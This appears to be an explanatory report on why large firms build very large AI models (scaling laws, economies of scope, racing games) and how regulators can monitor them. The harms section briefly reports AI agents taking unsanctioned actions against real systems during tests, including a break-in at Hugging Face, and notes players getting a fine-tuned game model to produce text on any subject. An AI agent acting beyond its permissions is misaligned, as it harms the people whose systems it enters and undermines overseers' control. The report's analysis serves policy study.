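# Why large technology firms build very large AI models, and how regulators can monitor the risks

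## The regulator's task and the terms it needs

A small number of technology companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. They put most of their effort into a few very large models, each of which can write, program, interpret images and operate a computer, and they sell access to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few firms can afford. Products that other firms build on a model inherit its capabilities and flaws. Governments, including the European Union in 2024 and California in 2025, have started to write rules for the developers, and regulators now have to find out whether the firms are keeping their risks under control.

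The worry about these firms is that sensible managers who mean no harm will release or use a model before they understand it, because of pressure from costs, rivals and their own careers. A regulator therefore has to watch the pressures on a firm as well as its products, working from outside and with much less information than the firm has.

### General-purpose models, training compute and frontier developers

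A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes, unlike a program for one job such as reading X-rays. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal category to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many other products.

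A current example is the model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up of vendors' announcements, gives Anthropic's own scores for Fable 5.2 on tests as varied as software engineering, operating a computer and a very hard general examination. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that it has vetted. The model and the product are therefore different things, and an official who has tried only Fable 5.2 has not seen everything that the underlying model will do.

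Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates these figures, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can work it out before anyone has tested the model. The total depends partly on how it is defined. The California law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but not the computation a model uses while answering. That omission is becoming more important, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques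 and to extra computation at the time of use.

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, is one by any definition, but other firms are harder to classify. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI": some definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones of the moment, as firms' commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit did, while others set a fixed amount of training compute, and some critics call the term hype. The choice of definition affects which firms count as frontier developers. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues, who apply California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to outside estimates of compute, place both firms below it. A fixed threshold is easier to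 apply, but with compute growing as fast as Epoch AI estimates, it will fall behind the frontier within a few years, while a relative definition will remain current.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse was harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly in malicious uses such as faked political videos. Accidents were harm from systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the person or machine nearest to the harm. They argued that this leads policymakers to remedies for that link alone, such as punishing the culprit or making the engineer more careful.

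They proposed a structural perspective as a complement. Structural risk comes from the incentives and setting in which people act, rather than from malice or a single malfunction. One test is to ask whether the danger would fall if one person or firm behaved differently. They argued that in many situations it would stay about the same, because others face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking what set the snow moving.

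Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure from the market and from inside the company would have remained.

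The technology also influences its surroundings. AI that tracks missile launchers more accurately could tempt a frightened state to strike early in a crisis, and AI that favours large companies could produce monopolies. Both could happen without a malfunction or a malicious user. The Uber pattern matters most for supervising firms, though the report also discusses monopoly below as a harm in its own right.

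The idea of structural risk has drawn two objections. The first is that the categories overlap. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, note that the Uber crash also fits under "accident", since some incompetence was involved, and that a misused model may have reached the misuser because its developers had reputational reasons to publish it. They conclude that structure is a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a particular risk. The second objection, which one of them made in a later comment, is that most of the abstraction is unnecessary, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the concept but concedes much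 of the point, holding that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. This seems right, and it matters little to a regulator, because the concept is still useful for deciding where to intervene even though it is poor at sorting risks into categories.

Krueger (2023) also objected to the terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain when hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. He thought most of the danger is structural, like climate change. Replying to his post, Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation had done wrong. Steven Byrnes added that the US presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had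 a good point but still thought "structural" often describes reality better.

*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) warns that when responsibility for a risk is spread over many parties, rules become harder to write and enforce. Asking separately what produced a risk and how much blame the people involved deserve would resolve much of the disagreement. Competition helps to explain why the Uber engineers switched the brake off, but it does not settle whether they were entitled to.

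### What "without ill intent" covers

Lawyers divide blame more finely than the terms "accident" and "misuse" do. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed the levels, in descending order, as intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the actor should have known about) and accident (a chance nobody could have expected the actor to know about).

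Suppose a developer releases a model and an intruder uses it to break into a hospital's network. If the developer wanted the hospital attacked, it acted with malice, which is the only case that "without ill intent" excludes. If its testers had found that the model could do this and managers released it anyway to meet a date, the firm was reckless. If nobody ran the test, although careful developers run it routinely, the firm was negligent. If it ran every test a careful firm would run and found nothing, it made a blameless error. Oblique intent, where a firm is certain of an effect but does not want it for its own sake, falls awkwardly between malice and recklessness. An example is the electricity that a new data centre will draw.

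All of these except malice are compatible with decent motives, so a regulator learns little from a firm's good intentions. Recklessness, negligence and blameless error differ in what the firm knew, or should have known, when it decided, and the evidence for that is in test results and internal messages. California's legislators seem to have had something like this in mind. The text that AGORA reproduces prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected.

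If firms were liable only for risks they actually knew about, those that tested least would have an advantage. A negligence standard removes that advantage, provided that someone can specify which tests a careful developer would have run.

### The harms a monitoring regime is for

Five kinds of harm give a regulator reason to watch these firms, and they come to light in very different ways.

- Misuse of capable models. Schwab and colleagues name help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive hacking. Kilian's illustration is a drug-discovery system that its users deliberately repurposed, and that generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons in under six hours. It is some years old and involved a specialised system, so it shows how little effort the change of purpose took, and says nothing directly about today's general-purpose models.
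- Unintended actions by models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, Schwab and colleagues report. The best-known case that month was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.
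- Unreliable products. The Uber car belongs here. For recent years there is a rough count: the AI Incident Database, a public register, listed 362 incidents in 2025 against 233 in 2024. Those totals mix many kinds of failure and depend on who bothers to report, and Schwab and colleagues treat them only as a sign of a rising pattern.
- Concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey of experts in successive rounds) with 272 participants, describes this as power and resources gathering in groups that own or have access to powerful AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, puts it down to the scale of computing, data and infrastructure that development requires. A small, everyday instance comes from TecAdmin's list of eight models that four firms released within ten days of November 2026. Customers can reach every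 one of them only through the vendor's service, and the same page warns of price changes and retirements in December that may affect code already in use. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, accordingly advise organisations to take their dependence on a provider into account when they choose a model.
- Energy use, together with the materials and carbon that go into the hardware. *Expert Assessment* takes up the term "responsibility gap" for what happens when firms disclose little and the people who bear the environmental costs live far from those who cause them: the law finds it hard to get a grip on anyone.

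The Delphi study also lists competition as a risk, because a developer in a race is more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. For a regulator, it makes more sense to treat competition as a cause of several of the other risks. Racing here means developing AI faster than firms would choose to if they could all slow down together.

### What the firm knows and the regulator does not

Outsiders can detect some of these harms once a firm has released a model, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the firm before or without public release, produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the firm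 uses them. Regulators therefore depend on what the firm chooses to disclose. The internal versions may well be riskier than the released ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems with permission to change code or launch training runs.

The gap also undermines the usual way of enforcing a law, in which officials establish that a firm falls under it, demand documents, judge them and then act. Officials may need to know a developer's training compute or its models' capabilities to establish that an AI law applies, but they cannot demand those facts until they have established that it does. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a 2025 US federal bill that would let officials ask for code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would already have to know whom to ask. They contrast this with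 American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but only from thin evidence. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores. It speculated that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 exceeded 10^25 FLOP because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. Governments are hardly better placed, since the compute thresholds that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examines all depend on figures that developers report themselves.

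Handing over documents would remove only part of AI firms' advantage over regulators. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI firms and those who request evidence from them, including the model, the data, design documents, usage logs, computing power and analysis tools. An agency that receives a model's weights can learn very little from them without the computers to run the model.

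The firm does not know everything either. Kilian notes that frontier systems show unexpected capabilities, some of which initial testing misses. So a regulator can get some of the information it lacks by legally demanding the developer's files. Other information will stay unknown until someone tests for it, so a regime that only collects documents will miss it.

Before designing anything, a regulator needs to understand why firms build such large models so fast. That means knowing what one very large model earns, how rivals affect the pace, and what managers and staff inside the firm stand to gain. The regulator's work then has five steps. First, it chooses which firms and models to watch. Second, it decides what they must disclose, starting with the safety framework, a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Third, it checks those disclosures,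 usually with the help of an outside assessor, an auditor or evaluator independent of the developer. Fourth, it arranges to hear quickly of any reportable incident, a failure serious enough that a law or code obliges the developer to tell the authorities. Fifth, it tries to change what firms gain from speed, for instance through a common rule, a limit that binds every competing developer at once. Disclosure comes before checking because firms must be required to make claims before anyone can check them. The steps also repeat, because an incident may well expose a model that the regulator had not thought to watch.

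## Why one very large model pays

Firms build very large models mainly because they can forecast how much better a bigger model will be before they pay to train it, and because they can sell the same model in many products. They do so even though a very large model is expensive to train and much cheaper programs already do many useful jobs.

### Scaling laws and the budget

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. They measure its errors with a number called the loss, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls along a regular curve as model size, data and training compute grow. The curve is a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes as:

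L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, though the same form works for model size or data. L∞ is the floor, the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls close to a straight line.

In many language-model experiments α is small, so improvement takes a large increase in compute. If α is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute.

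A budget committee cares about certainty as well as price. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models. A developer can train a series of small models, fit a line to the results, and estimate what a much larger run will cost and roughly how low its loss will be. By contrast, most speculative research requires an open-ended sum for an uncertain return. Ganguli and colleagues thought the predictability of scaling would help to justify the spending inside large institutions. They worked at Anthropic, which develops such models, so they knew these decisions at first hand and also had an interest in them.

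The weak point in the case for very large models is the link between lower loss and revenue. Ganguli and colleagues relied on the fact that models with lower loss tend, on average, to perform better on useful tasks, but no scaling law predicts what customers will pay for the improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. Those laws have held while model size grew a millionfold, but they are observed regularities and could fail at scales nobody has tried. Their slope also differs between experimental settings, so a line fitted in one range is a guide only near that range.

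### Predictable on average, surprising in particular

Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers can predict a model's overall performance but not its specific abilities. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The researchers found similar jumps on a test of general knowledge and in writing computer programs. Because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, they compared predicting a specific ability to forecasting a day's weather, which is harder than forecasting a season's average.

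Some of the abruptness may come from how the answers are marked. A sum with one wrong digit counts as wrong, so a model that gets 43% of digits right will get only about 8% of three-digit answers right, while one that gets 93% of digits right will get about 80%. The underlying progress may therefore be smoother than the graph suggests, though a user would still find only the second model usable. These models are several generations old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still cannot reliably predict when a system will acquire a given capability, and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

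Regulators face a timing problem. A firm can finish the business case for a training run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, because the business case depends on the model's average performance. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by testing language models on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. Nobody had built the models for this task, but accuracy rose with size, and the largest model reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

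### How much of the gain comes from compute

Firms would have less reason to buy compute if a model's performance depended mostly on clever methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods. They collected training compute estimates and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, the period of release (which stands in for methods that all developers share), the developer (the "secret sauce"), and a remainder specific to each model.

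They corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute added about 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or 90% to about 95%.

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period to 85% for GPT-4.5 in the last, and the extra compute alone was enough to explain the whole gain. Shared methods and company advantages added a little, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset some of the gain. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Among smaller models, some developers got the same result with up to 61 times less compute than others. Compute therefore matters much more to a firm that wants the best model than to one that wants a decent model cheaply.

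The frontier result rests on less evidence than the number 809 suggests, because it comes from breaking down the scores of those two leading models. The compute figures for closed models are also outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, its largest known run, and the two are hard to reconcile. The conclusion still seems to hold. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would still account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds gained, using the same coefficient. Mertens and colleagues also reran the analysis without the most doubtful estimates, and compute was still the dominant factor.

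A more serious limit is that the study left out reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, for lack of data on the compute used at that stage. Adding the ten excluded models, including OpenAI's o1, made frontier progress look less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The study used one main test and checked the result on one other, a mathematics test on which compute accounted for about three-quarters of frontier progress. Several developers have since adopted long reasoning widely, so the finding describes the period just before that change.

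The same data also show signs of diminishing returns. Among the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on the same test and estimates a gain of only one or two percentage points per tenfold increase at the top of the curve. Part of this flattening is unavoidable on a test with a maximum score, so it is poor evidence about whether models are still improving on harder work.

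### One model, many products

Even a small improvement to a model can be worth its cost if a firm can sell it many times. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divided a developer's costs into three parts. Training is a large fixed cost, mostly for computing power and skilled staff. Fine-tuning, or further training on data for a particular purpose, costs much less, and the business customer often supplies the data. Running the model costs little per answer. The average cost per answer therefore falls as use grows, which economists call economies of scale. A model that can plan a holiday can also look for errors in code, and one model for both is cheaper than two, which economists call economies of scope.

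Suppose, for illustration, that a general model costs $1bn to train and $20m to adapt to each product, while a separate model for each product costs $100m. For 12 products, the general model costs $1.24bn in total and the separate models cost $1.2bn. For 13 products, the general model is cheaper, at $1.26bn against $1.3bn, and the gap widens with each additional product. For 30 products, it costs $1.6bn against $3bn.

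The break-even point is the fixed cost divided by the saving per product, here $1bn divided by $80m, or 12.5. It moves a long way when the figures change:

- If the larger model also costs $30m more to run over each product's life, the general model is cheaper only from the 21st product.
- If a separate model costs $40m, the general model is cheaper from the 51st.
- If a small model costs less than the $20m adaptation, the general model never catches up.

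The calculation favours firms with many products. Microsoft and Google each own a cloud business, a search engine and office software, so they can put one model into all three and reach existing customers. Vipra and Korinek found in 2023 that both companies had started to do this, and that developers were bundling their models with computing services and connections to customers' business software. Bundling saves customers from shopping around and makes entry more expensive for newcomers, who would have to match the whole bundle. Conversations with users also supply training data, though Vipra and Korinek thought this advantage was minor at the time. Their paper predates most of today's products, and its assumption that each answer costs little to produce fits reasoning models less well, since these use more computing power per answer.

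A developer without a search engine or an office suite can sell access to its model and let customers build the products. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a Morgan Stanley tool that drafts follow-up emails and meeting summaries for financial advisers, and a customer-service bot at Klarna, a payments company. Klarna said the bot handled 2.3 million chats in a month, the work of 700 agents, and that it expected the bot to add $40m to profits.

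A very large general model can also produce better results than a specialised one, which the invented example ignores. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, mainly on its own archive of financial news, filings and prices. It did better than GPT-3 on financial tasks and worse on others. According to Hasan and colleagues, OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, then outperformed it on finance too. GPT-4 was newer and far more expensive, so this one case does not show what a specialist model with the same budget could have done. It does show that a company that pays for its own model risks having a larger general one overtake it soon afterwards. Hasan and colleagues still expect specialised systems to do better on narrow, high-stakes work.

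Sharing one model creates a safety risk. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that made it generate text on any subject. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the game gave players unintended access to the general model.

### The case against bigger models

The best-known critique is *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024). Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The three accept that scale sometimes helps but think the field has become fixated on it. They show that on many tasks performance rises with model size and then levels off. A model of about one gigabyte does well at outlining organs in medical images, and 0.7 gigabytes is enough to detect objects in photographs, while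 a language model may need more than 20. On tables of business data, older methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train faster. Performance also varies as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes.

They argue that people believe in scale anyway because researchers win publications, jobs and funding by beating benchmarks, and large models beat benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks had leaked into the training data, which makes the scores doubtful. The cost of memory had barely changed in a decade, while the size of large models was doubling every five months, so fewer and fewer universities could take part.

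The critique is more persuasive about what buyers need than about what sellers gain. A hospital that wants to outline organs in scans has no use for a frontier model, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, which draws on the critique, sensibly suggests comparing every large model with a simpler baseline. But a company that wants one product to handle contracts, code and customer complaints cannot easily build it from a hundred small tools, and the seller earns money from the range of tasks even if a cheaper tool would be better for any one of them.

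Small language models are a more direct threat, because they are general too. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach cites examples from a paper by the researcher Sara Hooker. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Both small models are newer than the large ones they beat, so the comparison also reflects progress in methods. This fits the finding of Mertens and colleagues that the compute needed for a modest score fell about fiftyfold among major developers in roughly two years. Mertens and colleagues also list "teacher models", large models that a firm uses to train smaller ones, as a possible source of a developer's advantage. A large model may therefore earn back its cost even when most customers use the smaller models it helped train.

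If returns to compute keep shrinking, the leader's advantage should shrink as well. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue from a theoretical model that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in capability. This is compatible with the "Secret Sauce" study, which Thompson also co-wrote, because compute can be the main way to get ahead even as each further step ahead gets smaller. The disagreement is about whether customers will pay much more for a slightly better model. They probably won't for drafting emails, but they might for finding a flaw in a large program, where a wrong answer is worthless.

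Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further and argues that training at scale no longer protects a developer from competition at all. His main evidence is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to run. Someone who starts from such a model avoids the fixed cost, which is $1bn in the invented example above. He relies most on the example of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025. He says it matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6m.

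That figure needs care because, as Vipra and Korinek warn, published estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the trial runs before it. Grogan's essay is also a polemic. His claim that open models have caught up is strongest for "most tasks", but frontier developers earn their premium on the others. Eight months after he declared the era over, the firms behind November's releases were still selling access to closed models, so they evidently expect scale to be profitable. However, open-weight models limit what a developer can charge once its model is no longer ahead.

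### Compute and prices in 2025 and 2026

Rough estimates suggest that the cost of the largest training runs has risen steeply. Grogan collects estimates of about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5m for GPT-3, $60–100m for GPT-4 and $500m for GPT-4.5 in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimates that current frontier runs cost about $500m in computing alone, and expects the next generation to cost between $1bn and $10bn. It calls this investment a bet because many businesses are struggling to use AI and revenue may not follow.

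Training compute has followed a less regular path since GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its initial training than GPT-4.5 did, because OpenAI got better results from more intensive further training of a smaller model. Grogan takes this as proof that frontier capability no longer needs huge initial runs. A more cautious reading is that developers moved some of the compute to later training and to running the finished models. Epoch AI's figures don't settle the matter. Grok 4 was already a year old when it still held the record for training compute in July 2026, either because the biggest runs had stopped growing for a while or because developers had stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them.

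Training a model to any given level of ability has become cheaper, even as the most advanced models have become more expensive to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, a capability that took $500m of computing in 2025 would take about $55m in 2027 and under $20m in 2028, even if chips got no cheaper. Mertens and colleagues suspect that such gains also explain the falling prices that customers pay. They cite 2025 work by Epoch AI, which found that the price of using models had fallen rapidly, though unequally across tasks.

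Lower prices do not necessarily reduce revenue. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that when the price per unit falls, customers redesign their software around agents that reason for longer and use more tools, and so buy more computing in total. They call this a structural Jevons paradox, after the old observation that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Their argument is a mathematical model, which assumes that an AI model's economic value rises more than in proportion to the resources put into it. Their simulations test whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions are true. Unit prices have fallen and demand for compute has risen, which broadly matches the pattern they set out to explain.

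On these figures, a developer can charge a high price for a frontier model for perhaps a year or two before cheaper models can do the same work. A developer that has spent $500m on one therefore has good reason to put it into as many products as possible straight away. Each extra month of testing before release shortens the period in which the model earns most.

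## How rivals push each other to go faster

An extra month of testing costs a developer more when a rival is close behind. The developer loses a month of sales and may also permanently lose customers who build their software on the rival's model. The rival has the same problem, so each firm's speed depends on what it expects the other to do. Economists study such choices as games, and a game with two firms is enough to show how sensible managers can end up taking a risk that none of them wants.

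### Two firms and one prize

Suppose that two firms are competing to build a new AI system and that the winner will earn 100 (all numbers in this example are invented). Each firm chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. Firms that choose the same speed have an even chance of winning, while a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. There is also a risk of a disaster that leaves both firms with 0. Its probability is 5% if both firms are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are fast.

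A firm's expected payoff is 100 times its chance of winning times the chance that no disaster happens. If both firms are careful, each expects 100 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5. If only one is fast, it expects 100 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 68, and its careful rival expects 17. If both are fast, each expects 37.5.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47.5 | 17 |
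| Firm is fast | 68 | 37.5 |

A firm earns more by going fast whatever its rival does: 68 rather than 47.5 against a careful rival, and 37.5 rather than 17 against a fast one. Both firms therefore go fast. Each ends up with 10 less than if both had been careful, and the risk of disaster is five times as high. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms going fast is the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

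Each firm accounts for the chance that a disaster will destroy its own winnings and still finds the risk worth taking. It leaves out the loss to its rival, and the table does not include the losses of everyone outside the industry. A promise to be careful would not help, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would gain 20.5 by going fast.

Firms can gain from going fast even if speed gives them a much smaller advantage than in this example. With the same disaster probabilities, a firm gains from going fast if doing so raises its chance of beating a careful rival from 50% to about 56% or more.

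### The same game with a higher risk

Suppose the probability of disaster rises to 45% if one firm is fast and 60% if both are, with everything else unchanged. A fast firm facing a careful rival then has an expected payoff of 44, and the careful rival has an expected payoff of 11. If both firms are fast, each has an expected payoff of 20.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
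|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47.5 | 11 |
| Firm is fast | 44 | 20 |

Against a careful rival, a firm now does better to be careful as well (a payoff of 47.5 against 44). Against a fast rival, it still does better to be fast (20 against 11). Two outcomes are stable, one with both firms careful and one with both fast. Being careful is the better choice only if a firm is at least 72% sure that its rival will be careful, so two firms that both prefer the safe outcome can still race because neither is sure enough of the other.

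*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the odds of disaster determine which game the firms are playing, and lets readers enter their own estimates. With the numbers above, mutual care becomes stable only when the probability of disaster with one fast firm passes about 41%, a very high risk to require before slowing down. If the probability with two fast firms also rose to 80%, going fast would be worse than being careful even against a fast rival (10 against 11), and only mutual care would be stable.

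The firms may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one firm's managers believe the low probabilities and the other's believe the high ones. The less worried firm will go fast whatever its rival does. The more worried firm, knowing this, will compare 20 with 11 and go fast too. Persuading only the more worried firm of the danger will therefore not slow the race.

### More teams and more hostility

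The best-known formal model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In the model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team randomly receives a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

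Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on μ. It also raises the risk of disaster, but the team bears that extra risk only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n when there are n teams. Balancing the two gives a safety level of

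s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. A larger field is more dangerous because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners.

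Information raises the risk of disaster in this model, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. The two teams that chose complete safety when they knew nothing about capabilities have a 33% chance of disaster if each learns only its own, because a team that finds itself weak takes risks to make up for it. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%. The stronger team always wins in that case, but it chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is very little when its rival is just behind.

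*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and also finds that firms face more pressure to cut safety spending when they are close in capability, and that their expected payoffs are lower when there are more of them. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

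Public rankings of AI models come close to the case in which every developer knows its rivals' capabilities. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used data from LM Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences between pairs of answers, and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged behind rivals, and that the frontier had become more crowded. A crowded frontier is dangerous on Armstrong's account, but Raman and colleagues had no data on what developers spent on safety. They also found that developers kept distinct strengths and that customers' use spread across more developers. A firm can therefore stay in business by leading in one line of work without being first overall, which makes the market less of a winner-takes-all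 race than Armstrong and his colleagues assumed.

*Racing to the Precipice* makes two other assumptions that matter as much. The race happens only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down, and each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. But some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, probably also improves the product, and developers would keep doing that work despite competition.

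### Racing when the prize is not worth having

In Armstrong's model, winning always has some benefit for the team that wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that firms may race even when the expected losses from winning exceed the expected gains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

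They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

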